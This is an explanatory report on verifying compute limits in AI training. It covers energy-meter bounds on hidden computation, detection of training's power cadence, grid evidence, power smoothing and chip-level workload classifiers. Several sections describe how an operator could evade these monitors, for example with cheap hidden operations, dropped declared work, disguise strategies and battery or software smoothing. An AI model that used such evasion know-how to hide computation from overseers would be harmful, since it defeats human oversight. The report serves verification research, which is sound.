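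Voltage is the least certain factor. A chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock frequency, but Kimpson and colleagues could not control the clock on the cluster they used, so they assumed a 1.5-fold effect based on typical chip voltages. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, have since tested lower clock frequencies on H100s and GB200s during post-training. In the best case, GPU energy per training token fell by 28.2%, a 1.4-fold difference, while throughput fell by less than half a percent. However, much of the saving came from chips that were waiting for other chips, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of voltage. When the same chips took turns generating text and training on it, the reported savings were only 5 to 12%.

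Kimpson and colleagues tested 60 combinations of number format, memory use and data on the A100. Energy use ranged from 0.786 pJ per operation for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 pJ for 32-bit arithmetic on values chosen to flip as many bits as possible. That is a 25-fold range, before any deliberate change in voltage.

Ordinary software covers much less of this range, but the variation is still large enough to matter. Liu and colleagues estimated the energy use of various heavy workloads on the B200 by assuming a fixed energy per operation, and their estimates were off by 5.9% on average and 25% at worst. The average is close to the 5% prediction error used earlier for a whole campus. The error fell to 0.7% when they used measured counts of operations and data transfers inside the chip. But those counts come from the chip, which the operator controls, so a verifier would need a way to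 confirm that they were genuine.

Heavy work also tends to run at the chip's power limit, which is 1,000 watts for the B200. At that limit, a more efficient program finishes sooner instead of drawing less power. Liu and colleagues improved a matrix multiplication so that the chip worked about 5% faster at the same wattage. A power reading taken during the job would not have revealed the extra operations.

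### Spare energy and spare time

Kimpson and colleagues use β (beta) for the largest amount of hidden computation that the meter can't rule out. They express it as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. If β is 0.1, hidden work equal to a tenth of that capacity could go unnoticed.

In their scenario, the operator chooses the formats, data, clock speeds and idle states, and the verifier has only the meter reading and the declaration. They assume, in the verifier's favor, that the operator can't falsify the meter and that the declared work ran.

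Hidden work can only add energy, so the verifier raises an alarm only when the reading is too high for any honest explanation. The highest honest reading is the declared work at its greatest plausible cost, plus the greatest plausible overhead. To hide as much as possible below that level, an operator would do the declared work at its lowest cost, keep the overhead low, and use cheap operations for the hidden work. The energy limit is therefore

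hidden operations = [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + (E_high − E_low)] ÷ r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, E_high and E_low are the highest and lowest overhead energy for the period, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. This limit rises with the amount of declared work because the verifier is uncertain how much energy each declared operation uses.

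The machine's capacity also limits hidden work. If the declared work uses a share h of that capacity, it leaves at most 1 − h of the machine's time free. The operator could use that time for operations in a faster number format. An A100 can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the hidden work could use the equivalent of up to 2 × (1 − h) of the machine's 16-bit capacity.

The operator has to stay within both limits, so β is whichever is smaller.

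### The A100 results

To quantify the limits, Kimpson and colleagues assume the verifier has confirmed that the declared work ran in a 16-bit format. This narrows the range of energy per operation from 25-fold to twofold (1.10 to 2.19 pJ).

They measured the overhead by recording an A100 in several idle states, from a cold chip to one that had just finished heavy work. With an allowance for meter error, the overhead was between 59.8 and 101.0 watts, a range of 41.2 watts. To measure the energy used by hidden work, they added more and more operations to a fixed job in a ten-second window and recorded how fast the energy rose. The least energy-intensive 8-bit operations added about 0.51 pJ each. This figure is lower than the 0.786 pJ from the earlier test because it excludes the power the chip would have drawn anyway.

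An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. With these values, the energy limit is about 2.14h + 0.26, and the time limit is 2 × (1 − h).

| Declared utilization (h) | Limit from spare energy | Limit from spare time | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
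| 100% | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

Hidden computation is limited by the chip's idle time and by how much extra energy its declared work could explain. As utilization rises, the declared work could explain more energy, but idle time shrinks, reaching zero on a fully used chip. The worst case for the verifier is at 42% utilization, where the two limits meet.

The figure of 1.16 comes from one second at that level, in which the chip performs 131 trillion declared operations. Those operations could use anywhere from 144 to 287 joules on their own. The difference is 143 joules, and uncertainty about the overhead adds 41 more. At 0.51 pJ per operation, 184 joules is enough for about 361 trillion hidden operations, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. The result can be greater than 1 because the hidden operations use 8-bit arithmetic, which is fast enough that the chip can just finish them in the remaining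 58% of the second.

A chip doing ordinary declared training at the 40% of peak speed assumed earlier would be very close to this worst case. If an inference server ran at 20% of peak speed, β would be 0.69.

Kimpson and colleagues describe 1.16 as an upper limit, and the true figure is probably lower. The formula assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work can all use as little energy as possible at the same time, and nobody has shown that a chip can do this. The formula also uses Nvidia's published peak speeds, and with the speeds the group reached, the limit would be 0.91. In a test on another A100, jobs containing hidden work of up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity passed the energy check. For this kind of chip, with the declared format confirmed, the most an operator could hide is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

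The limit drops to 0.66 if the verifier can assume that the hidden work also uses a 16-bit format. Kimpson and colleagues consider this reasonable for frontier model training because they don't think 8-bit integers are good enough for pre-training. The assumption may hold for the A100, whose only 8-bit format is integers, but newer chips also support 8-bit floating-point numbers, which *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) lists for the H100. If Epoch AI is right that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, a verifier shouldn't rely on the lower limit for current hardware.

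### Running the declared work again

A verifier could narrow the range of energy the declared work could have used by repeating that work on its own chips with the same data. The operator then couldn't attribute a high reading to data that takes more energy to process. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that this would lower β from 1.16 to 0.34. The worst case would move to 83% utilization, because extra declared work would no longer do much to conceal hidden computation.

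This only helps if energy measurements on the verifier's chips apply to the operator's chips. Measurements on three more A100s were within 2–3% of those on the first. Kimpson and colleagues therefore assume a remaining uncertainty of 0.05 pJ per operation, but they did not compare different chip models, firmware or cooling systems. If the uncertainty were 0.2 pJ, as it might be between different manufacturers' chips, β would be about 0.54.

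The verifier also has to know the clock frequency of the operator's chips, since the voltage depends on it. Otherwise it might repeat the work at a different voltage from the operator's, which would bring back the assumed 1.5-fold uncertainty. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that β would then stay at around 1, so repeating the work would achieve almost nothing. They suggest three ways to establish the clock frequency: have the chips report it in a form the verifier can authenticate, require facilities to lock their clocks, or detect it from outside through electromagnetic emissions. None of these is ready to deploy, so no verifier could reach a β of 0.34 today.

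Auditors can also repeat work to check that the declared work happened. The calculation of β depends on this, and a power meter can't confirm it. However, chips round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hawkeye* that an auditor who repeats a correct computation may therefore get a different result. Over a whole training run, these small differences can build up until the two models have different weights.

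For inference, this problem looks largely solvable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran language models repeatedly with common software and got results identical to the last bit, as long as the chip model, the software versions, the number format, the way the model was divided among chips, and the number of requests processed together stayed the same. The only exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. An operator who recorded those conditions could no longer blame a mismatch on rounding.

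Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the results of several Nvidia chips, including the A100 and H100. A verifier could therefore check an answer without owning the same hardware. Checking the energy would still require the right kind of chip running at the right clock frequency.

The verifier wouldn't have to repeat everything. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a 2026 working draft, proposes that the verifier choose random samples after the work is finished. By then, the verifier would already hold hashes of the operator's records. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the file's contents, but it no longer matches if anyone changes them, so the operator couldn't rewrite the records undetected after learning which jobs the verifier had picked.

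A matching answer still doesn't prove that the work ran on the metered chips. Cankaya found that different A100s produce identical results, so an operator could do the declared inference at another site with the same kind of chip and use the metered chips for something else. The experiments covered only inference, so they don't show that a verifier could check a long training run the same way.

### Assuming more about the hidden work

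Kimpson and colleagues get β below 0.34 by assuming more about what the operator's chips are doing. A verifier can't check those assumptions with the meter, so they are different in kind from repeating the declared work.

The largest reduction comes from the energy assumed for each hidden operation. The 0.51 pJ figure is for multiplying zeros, which is useless for building a model. For a more realistic figure, the group took a layer from Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, converted it to 8-bit arithmetic and ran it on real text. The more efficient of two versions used at least 2.53 pJ per operation. If all hidden operations use that much, the same spare energy allows only a fifth as many, and β falls to 0.071.

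That figure comes from one layer of an already trained model, and the group tested only two versions of it. They don't claim that all useful computation takes this much energy. A verifier relying on 0.071 would have to show that no useful form of training takes less energy on the chips in question.

Once the other energy uses are known precisely, overhead is the main source of uncertainty. The lowest idle reading came from a cold chip that had not yet loaded any software, but a chip doing declared work all day is never in that state. Excluding the cold readings reduces the width of the overhead range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and lowers β to 0.059. A trusted sensor that measured overhead directly could lower β to 0.030.

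### From one chip to a 500 MW campus

These results are for single A100s in one cluster with one version of Nvidia's driver. Kimpson and colleagues give no limit for a whole facility and call the extension to many chips an open question. Applying their figures to the 500 MW campus is therefore only illustrative and assumes that its 385,000 H100-equivalents behave as the A100s did.

At 10^15 operations per second per chip, the campus could perform about 3×10^27 operations in 90 days (7.8×10^6 seconds) if every chip ran at peak speed. With β at 0.059, the hidden share is

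385,000 × 10^15 × 7.8×10^6 × 0.059 ≈ 1.8×10^26 operations.

The table repeats the calculation for the other values of β. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper limit on β | Hidden operations possible in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran, in its declared 16-bit format | 1.16 | 3.5×10^27 |
| Its energy cost, from repeating it at a known clock frequency | 0.34 | 1.0×10^27 |
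| Hidden work costs at least as much as the tested language-model layer | 0.071 | 2.1×10^26 |
| No chip is in a cold idle state | 0.059 | 1.8×10^26 |
| The overhead, from a trusted sensor | 0.030 | 9×10^25 |

Even 1.8×10^26 operations is 180 times the 10^24 limit in the draft agreement from Scher and colleagues. It is also more than the 1.2×10^26 operations in the earlier example, where an operator diverted a tenth of the campus for 90 days. So a verifier who met every condition down to 0.059 still could not use the total energy to rule out that run.

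Looser agreements are easier to enforce. A campus-wide β of 0.071 or less would rule out a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP at this site, though the operator could still split the run across several campuses. With β at 0.34, a run of that size would be about the largest the operator could hide.

Because β is a fraction of capacity, the number of operations an operator can hide keeps growing over time, so metering the site for longer doesn't solve the problem. At a β of 0.059, the hidden total passes 10^24 operations after about twelve hours. Ruling out a run of 10^24 operations over 90 days would require a β of around 0.0003, nearly 200 times lower than the best figure Kimpson and colleagues reach without directly measuring the overhead.

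A real facility would probably be harder to check than this illustration suggests. Kimpson and colleagues took their energy readings from a counter inside the chip, while a meter on the building's supply would also register cooling and power-conversion losses, which would make the overhead more uncertain. A single chip at full utilization has no room for hidden work, so β is zero. But on a campus with one meter, an operator could spread the declared work unevenly, and the energy saved on the busy chips could offset the energy used by hidden work on other chips.

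A perfect meter shows exactly how much energy the site used. If the reading is higher than any honest version of the declared work could explain, something undeclared is using power, and if it is zero, the chips are off. A low reading is less conclusive, because an A100 with no declared work has a β of 0.26. At that level, the verifier can't distinguish some hidden computing from a chip that is idle but still warm.

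An energy reading within the range expected from honest operation can't show how many operations took place or what they were for. The working draft on mutually trusted chips argues that even a correct count of training operations would be too coarse to expose covert development, and that verifiers need evidence about individual jobs.

The limits also don't apply if the operator drops declared work to make room for a secret run. The β formula assumes all the declared work was done, so the hidden run could use the energy and machine time declared for the dropped work, in addition to whatever β allows. To catch this, a verifier would need to prove that some of the declared work never ran or find signs of training in the power readings.

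Kimpson and colleagues use only total energy. In their model, the operator can freely vary the energy used per operation and the overhead from moment to moment, so a detailed record of power over time gives no more information about the number of operations than the total does. Real chips are less flexible because their power and clock frequency can change only at a limited rate, and the group expects that a verifier who accounted for this could set a tighter limit. They also note that the timing of changes in power might help identify the kind of work, which their calculation doesn't cover.

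## Can a fast facility meter recognize training?

A diverted run that displaces other work can leave a campus's total load almost unchanged, but it changes how that load varies from second to second. Large training runs make power rise and fall in a regular cycle, often about once a second, while inference doesn't. A verifier with a meter fast enough to record the cycle might therefore recognize training without knowing how much power the campus should draw.

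### Why training has a steady rhythm

The chips in a large training run usually work in step. Each one computes its share of an iteration, then all exchange results, and none can start the next iteration until the exchange ends. Computing takes much more power than exchanging data, as Choukse, Warrier and colleagues explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. Power draw therefore rises and falls with each iteration, and this regular pattern is the run's iteration cadence.

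Because the chips all wait at the same moment, their power swings add up instead of averaging out, as *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) notes for jobs with thousands of chips. If 10,000 chips each swing by 300 W at the same time, the total moves by 3 MW. If each chip swings at its own random times, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by about √10,000 × 300 W, or 30 kW.

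The power of a single H100 can fall by 80% almost instantly when it stops computing, according to *EasyRider* (2026). The drop across a whole run is probably smaller. In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) assume an average drop of 30%, with computing taking up 55–80% of each cycle. They set the cycle frequency between 0.5 and 1.5 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) because grid-monitoring reports had linked AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz.

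Inference also proceeds in steps, each of which adds a word or part of a word to every answer in progress. But a server adds new requests and drops finished ones after every step, so the steps vary in length and power use. Servers answering different customers don't need to synchronize their steps, and new prompts cause short bursts of power use at random times. The load therefore fluctuates at many frequencies, none of them steady.

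### A simulated data center

Kimpson, Baker and Graham built a detector for the iteration cadence in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, published in October 2026. They had no readings from a real facility, so they tested it on simulated ones. They took the training part of the simulation from Ko and Zhu, who had developed it to study grid stability, and wrote the inference part themselves.

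In the simulated data center, one main job uses 90% of the AI power. Four small training runs share 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs (which adapt an existing model) share the last 5%. The main job is either a secret training run or the inference that the operator declared, and the detector must determine which from five minutes of meter readings. The small jobs produce weak cadences in both cases, so detecting a cadence isn't enough to show that the main job is training.

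The group made the main run's cadence drift. Each iteration finishes only when the slowest chip does, so one overheated chip or congested network link slows the whole run. Such faults can cut a run's speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours, and daily temperature changes shift it by another 1–2%. A detector tuned to one fixed frequency may stop detecting the run when its speed changes.

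The simulation also makes inference noisy on purpose. Within the range of frequencies that the detector searches, simulated inference fluctuates more overall than training, but its strongest frequency stands out from the others only about a tenth as much as training's does.

### Following a frequency as it drifts

The detector first turns the readings into a spectrogram, a chart of how strongly the load varies at each frequency over time. It cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping 16-second frames and calculates the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz in each frame. A steady cadence appears as a bright horizontal line, and a drifting one as a line that bends.

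A program called a Viterbi tracker then looks for the path across the chart that best fits such a line. A path consists of one frequency from each frame, and its score is

V = (total contrast along the path − total number of frequency steps it moves) ÷ 36

The contrast of a frequency is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its strength to the median strength in the same frame. A frequency 20 times as strong as the median therefore adds about 3 points to a path's score, while moving up or down by one frequency between frames subtracts 1 point. As a result, a path usually scores higher by following a bright line as it slowly bends than by jumping between random bright spots.

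There are about 10^49 possible paths, far too many to check one by one. The tracker works through the chart frame by frame and keeps only the best path so far to each of the 23 frequencies. When two paths meet at the same point, the worse one can't become the better one later, so dropping it never loses the best path overall. Engineers have used this method in sonar, and physicists have used it to search for gravitational waves from spinning stars whose frequency wanders.

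The tracker always finds a best path, even when no training is going on, so the group set a threshold for raising the alarm. The threshold was a score of about 0.91, which 1% of the simulated inference cases exceeded. In one inference-only example, the best path scored 0.73.

### How well it worked

The tracker detected every training run when the cadence was steady or drifted by up to 0.4 Hz (one standard deviation). With 1.5 Hz of drift, the most tested, it detected 96%. A simpler method that looks for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady cadence, 59% with 0.1 Hz of drift and 23% with 0.4 Hz.

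For comparison, the group approximated the best test possible with complete knowledge of how both kinds of load behave on average, and this approximation detected every run. The tracker came within 4 percentage points of that detection rate with much less information, but only on loads that follow the group's model.

The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because the group set the alarm level so that two of 200 simulated inference cases exceeded it. The true rate could be from about 0.3% to 3.6%. Even at 1%, testing every five-minute window at 500 sites would produce more than 1,400 false alarms a day.

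The group combines the windows. Each window gets a p-value, p, which is the chance that inference alone would score at least as high. The verifier calculates 1 ÷ (2√p) for each window, keeps a running product of the results, and raises the alarm when the product passes 1,000. An ordinary inference window with a p-value of 0.5 multiplies the product by 0.7, so the product tends to shrink during inference. The lowest p-value the group could measure was 1 in 5,001, which multiplies the product by 35. Two such windows are enough to raise the alarm, so a verifier could catch an obvious training run in ten minutes.

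If the windows are independent, this test has at most a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, it raised three false alarms. A real verifier wouldn't know when a secret run might begin, though, and after months of honest operation the product would have shrunk so much that a new run would take a long time to bring it back up. Restarting the test every day would solve this, and across 500 sites it would produce about one false alarm every two days, which inspectors could probably handle.

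### The slowest meter that works

A meter must read often enough to record both the high and low parts of each cycle. If it reads once a second and the load cycles at exactly 1 Hz, every reading falls at the same point in the cycle, and the load looks constant.

Averaging causes a similar problem. Many meters report the average power since some earlier moment, and if that period is one second, each reading covers a whole 1 Hz cycle and the swing disappears. In general, averaging over τ seconds multiplies a swing at frequency f by

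sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)

Averaging power readings over half a second leaves 64% of a 1 Hz swing, while averaging over a full second removes it completely. The table shows how many runs the tracker detected with different meters at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Readings per second | Averaging period | Training runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | About 100% |
| 2 | None | About 100% |
| 1 | None | 33% |
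| 0.5 | None | No better than chance |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |

The meter therefore needs to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. Two readings a second are enough even for a cadence above 1 Hz, because the tracker can still detect it at the false, lower frequency where it appears. A meter that filters out fast changes to prevent such false frequencies, as many instruments do, would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range of cadences.

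A meter's precision matters much less than its speed. The group assumed meter noise of about 0.5% of the average reading, roughly the accuracy of a good billing meter, and the fluctuations of inference itself were about 10,000 times stronger in the spectrum than that noise.

### An operator who tries to hide

The group also simulated an operator who knows exactly how the detector works and alters the run to avoid it. Most of the strategies tested barely affected the tracker, but the strongest hid up to 73% of five-minute windows. Over a full day of readings, the combined test still caught 87% of the runs that used that strategy, and about half of those within the first hour. For nearly all of the runs that escaped, watching for longer wouldn't have helped.

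Hiding training also required more computation. An operator using the strongest strategy needed 93% more to train an equally good model, or 81% more after careful tuning. Another strategy, which hid about half of the windows, needed 267% more. The group measured these increases on a model with 30 million weights, which is tiny compared with the models an agreement would restrict. Nobody knows whether the increase would be similar for a large model, or whether strategies the group didn't think of would require less computation.

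A 93% penalty would hurt a company racing its competitors, but it might not stop a government that has plenty of chips and faces a low limit. At that penalty, the diverted tenth of a 500 MW campus in the earlier example would still match an honest run of about 6×10^25 operations, 60 times the limit in the draft from Scher and colleagues. The 87% daily chance of detection is probably the better deterrent.

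### Would it catch a tenth of a campus?

A run that uses 90% of a site's AI power is more like taking over the site than diverting part of it. At 20%, the smallest share the group tested, the tracker still detected every run, but the other 80% of the power went to more training and fine-tuning. Those jobs have their own cadences and may have caused some of the detections. The tests don't cover a run that uses a tenth of a campus while the rest does inference.

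A rough calculation suggests that it might still be detectable. Of the 50 MW that the diverted chips draw, about 44 MW reaches the computing equipment, and 30% of that is a swing of 13 MW. The other 450 MW serves customers. Suppose that each independent group of servers fluctuates by 40% of its peak power, as in the simulation. If there are 100 groups of 4.5 MW, their combined fluctuation is

0.4 × 4.5 × √100 = 18 MW.

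If there are 10,000 groups of 45 kW each, their combined fluctuation is only 1.8 MW. That fluctuation is spread over frequencies from 0.1 to 4 Hz, while most of the training swing is near one frequency, so the swing is easier to pick out. Dividing a campus into many small, independent services would therefore help the verifier. But someone would have to simulate or measure this case before an inspector could rely on it.

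Smaller runs would be much harder to find. A 90-day run of 10^24 operations would produce a swing of only about 0.1 MW, far below the fluctuation of the surrounding inference even in the more favorable example.

The cadence may also be slower than the simulation assumes. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements from real H100 jobs in which the swings repeated at intervals from one second to tens of seconds. The tracker doesn't search below 0.3 Hz, or one cycle every 3.3 seconds, and a 20-second cycle wouldn't fit into one of its 16-second frames. The verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames, but would then need to watch for longer.

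### Permitted training and other loads with a rhythm

The tracker detects a regular cycle, but permitted and forbidden training runs produce the same cycle. The verifier can't use it to identify the job or predict how large the job will become. To estimate the size, the verifier would have to go back to energy readings, which put only a loose bound on hidden computation, as the β calculation showed.

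This is a serious problem at a site where the operator may still run the many small experiments that the draft from Scher and colleagues allows, because a tracker there would raise the alarm constantly. It would be far more useful at a site the operator has declared inference-only, where any strong cadence needs an explanation. An agreement could encourage inference-only sites by requiring operators to keep permitted training in separate buildings with their own meters.

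Even at an inference site, the verifier would mistake some innocent loads for training. The group simulated five kinds of load that resemble training but don't produce a trained model, including requests that arrive at regular intervals and a scientific program that repeats the same calculation. They tested a more elaborate classifier, which uses eight measures of the power signal, alongside other rules. Every rule labeled each of the five loads as training at least 97% of the time. Some ordinary AI services might also be mislabeled. For example, a company that runs a model on a large batch of test questions may send them in regular rounds.

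Hardware can also produce regular fluctuations in power. In the A100 that the group measured, the chip's own power controls caused a fluctuation at 0.31–0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. These fluctuations should matter less at a large site, because the controls of different chips aren't synchronized. A verifier could list the frequencies that each data center's equipment produces, as physicists who search for gravitational waves do for their own equipment. Making the list would require access to the facility, and a cadence near a listed frequency would be harder to interpret.

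### What grid instruments have recorded

No one has tested the tracker on a real data center. The group measured a single A100, but this is a poor substitute because a single chip doesn't have to wait for others, and its power varied by only about 0.4% with each iteration. Ko and Zhu found no public measurements of the newest AI data centers, so they took their figures from studies of smaller systems. The inference model has even less support, because the group hasn't compared it with measured power.

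The closest real evidence comes from the grid. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) examines about a year of readings taken around a 100 MW data center in the utility Dominion Energy's territory. The readings came from synchrophasor units, which measure voltage and current many times a second and timestamp each reading so that engineers can compare different places on the grid.

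In July 2025, a power line near the data center went out of service, and the load on the remaining line began to swing by 10–15 MW. Older readings showed the same 0.4 Hz cycle before the outage, which at first seemed to have made the grid unstable. The engineers traced the cycle to one of the two connections that supply the data center and concluded that the load there was rising and falling by itself. The outage had only shifted more of the swing onto the remaining line.

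This is encouraging for a verifier because instruments on the grid detected the swing without the data center owner's help, and the swing was about as large as the 13 MW estimated for a diverted tenth of a 500 MW campus. However, the instruments had to be close to the data center. At the next large substation, the swing was divided among several lines and transformers, and the nearest power plant showed no meaningful response.

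The same readings show how hard it would be to define normal behavior. The cycle was 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024 and never returned to that frequency. The most common frequency over the year was 0.2 Hz, which is below the tracker's range. The tracker might still detect a 0.2 Hz cycle if it had sharp edges, because it would also produce weaker cycles at multiples of that frequency. Each pattern lasted at least several days. The engineers didn't establish what the computers were doing, so the swings may or may not have come from training.

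In another case on Dominion's grid, instruments recorded an oscillation of more than 14 Hz that lasted about two hours and came from an area with many data centers. Cheerla (2026) reports in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* that backup power equipment at one facility caused the oscillation, and that the owner confirmed this. The frequency was far above the usual training cadence, but the case shows that an oscillation from a data center doesn't have to come from its computing. Cheerla also points out that grid recordings don't always show why a load changed.

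Many of the necessary instruments are already in place. NASPI, a North American group that promotes synchrophasors, describes them as widely deployed for detecting oscillations of about 0.1–2 Hz, which includes the tracker's whole range. NASPI is concerned that AI data centers may also cause faster oscillations that these instruments can't measure well. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, issued its highest-level alert in May after observing "significant oscillations" and sudden drops in load from large computing sites, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026).

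### Smoothing and batteries

Utilities consider these swings dangerous and want data centers to remove them. A swing at the wrong frequency can make a distant part of the grid oscillate, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) warns that the results could range from flickering lights to blackouts. In 2019, a steam turbine in Florida caused a 200 MW oscillation that reached New England at 50 MW and lasted 18 minutes. *EasyRider* reports that some new data-center projects have been refused because of the instability training could cause.

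Southern Company now allows a large site no more than 10 MW of variation in any 0.1 Hz band between 0.1 and 5 Hz, according to Cheerla. A secret training run could still be visible under this limit. A 13 MW swing with sharp edges is spread over several frequencies, so it might meet the limit without any smoothing, depending on how the utility calculates the variation. But a company that installs equipment to meet the limit may remove much more of the swing than it has to.

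One way to smooth the power pulses from training is to keep the chips busy with useless calculations while they wait for each other. Meta did this at its 150 MW site with a program that can use almost 800 watts per chip and yields the hardware when the real job needs it. Ardestani and colleagues report that the program "completely mitigated" the pulses and slowed the job by less than 3%. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program that the company has used on real training jobs.

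Nvidia builds power smoothing into its hardware. It says operators of its GB200 chips can limit how fast power rises and set a minimum power level. The newer GB300 racks also store energy, according to Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*. Oracle says the built-in smoothing in some newer Nvidia racks lasts only one to two years, depending on use, and doesn't consider it a practical long-term solution. *EasyRider* describes a prototype rack with its own batteries and filters, which spread an almost instant 80% drop in power over tens of seconds. A power swing that repeats once per second would hardly show on the supply to such a rack.

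Large batteries can also smooth the load of a whole site. S&P Global (2026) lists battery projects running or under construction at Colossus 1 and 2 and at Stargate in Abilene, and says batteries can address the uneven load of AI training, among other problems. Fortune (2026) reports that GW Ranch, a planned off-grid data center in West Texas, will have 1.8 GW of battery storage next to its gas plant.

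Data centers accounted for around 75% of the batteries that US customers installed on their own side of the utility meter in the first half of 2026, up from 21% in 2024, according to Latitude Media's *How the AI boom has impacted US battery storage so far*. Many of these batteries also provide backup power or help gas turbines run efficiently, so the figure doesn't measure how many AI sites smooth their load, and there doesn't seem to be a public count. Still, smoothing is common enough at the largest new sites that a verifier should expect to find it there, and finding it wouldn't be evidence of cheating.

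Partial smoothing may not affect detection much. When the group simulated power equipment that filtered out half of the swing around the cadence, the tracker's detection rate fell by at most 2 percentage points. Filtering out 90–100% of the swing near the middle of the range reduced the rate to 45–63%. The group didn't simulate a battery large enough to flatten the load completely, but they acknowledge that one would erase the signal at the facility meter.

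They reply that the verifier can move the meter. A battery that smooths the load has to sit between the grid and the chips, so a meter on the chip side would still record the swings. The verifier could also meter the battery itself, since it has to discharge during each burst of computing and recharge during each pause. This looks practical for a battery that serves a whole building or a row of racks. If the batteries are inside the racks, the verifier needs many more meters, much closer to the chips.

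Moving the meter from the building to the rack doesn't help against smoothing software, because the useless calculations keep the chips at a steady power and both meters would record the same flat load. Meta's aim was to protect the grid, though, so its software might leave swings that are too small to trouble a utility but large enough for the tracker to detect. Nobody has tested this. The verifier could also require operators to turn the software off at sites declared for inference, where the chips have no common cycle to smooth, but it would need access to the chips or their software to check that they had done so.

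## What do sensors closer to the chips add?

A sensor on a single chip's power supply can record details that are lost when a building's meter adds together the power of thousands of chips. A training step runs data through the model (the forward pass), works out how each weight should change (the backward pass), and then changes the weights (the optimizer update). Inference needs only the forward pass. The update mostly moves data to and from memory, so the chip's power dips during it, sometimes for only a few hundredths of a second. A meter that reads the whole building's load twice a second would miss the dip.

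*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) discussed recognizing training from records of how the hardware behaves. It cited classifiers with 95% accuracy on AI workloads, but warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Three studies from 2026 have since tested this approach on modern chips and against operators who try to hide what they're doing.

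### Three tests on individual chips

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a Rogowski probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. The probe is a coil that measures changes in the current through the cable it surrounds, and it took about ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open language models doing inference and training, and of 25 other workloads such as sorting and scientific calculations. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, then classified the recordings as training, inference or non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models that were absent from the examples used to fit it, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common class.

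Most of the ten million readings were unnecessary. Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second, because nearly all the useful signal lies at low frequencies. But the recordings were cleaner than they would be in practice. Every training recording contained at least one complete weight update, and the inference recordings covered only processing prompts, not generating answers.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used measurements that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speeds, instead of an outside sensor. They collected nine of these signals once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and mistook about 3% of the other work for training. When they fitted it on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth,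 it was over 99% accurate on undisguised work, so a verifier might not need a new classifier for every Nvidia chip model.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) also clamped a Rogowski probe to an H200, but to test whether the chip was running the workload its operator had declared. The test requires recordings only of permitted work.

| Study | Sensor | Sample | Question | Ordinary work | Hidden training |
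|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Outside probe, 10 million readings a second | One H200, 1,610 recordings of five seconds | Training, inference or neither? | 97% correct on unseen models | 48–88% of the hardest kind, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in signals, once a second | Nine chip models, 1,404 runs | Training or not? | 98.2% correct | 43% of the hardest kind |
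| Kimpson | Outside probe, 200,000 readings a second | One H200, 23.4 hours | Declared work or not? | One alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 episodes |

The tasks differ, so these percentages can't be compared directly. They also apply to short recordings. If a classifier got 3% of five-second windows wrong, it would make about 500 mistakes per chip per day, so a verifier would have to combine results across windows, as the facility-level tracker does.

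### How well disguises work

Gargiulo and Kulp tried four strategies for making training resemble inference, such as mixing real training steps with decoy inference. These strategies slowed training by 28% to 69% in the cases they report. To imitate an operator using a new strategy, they fitted the classifier to three strategies and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of recordings for all but one strategy.

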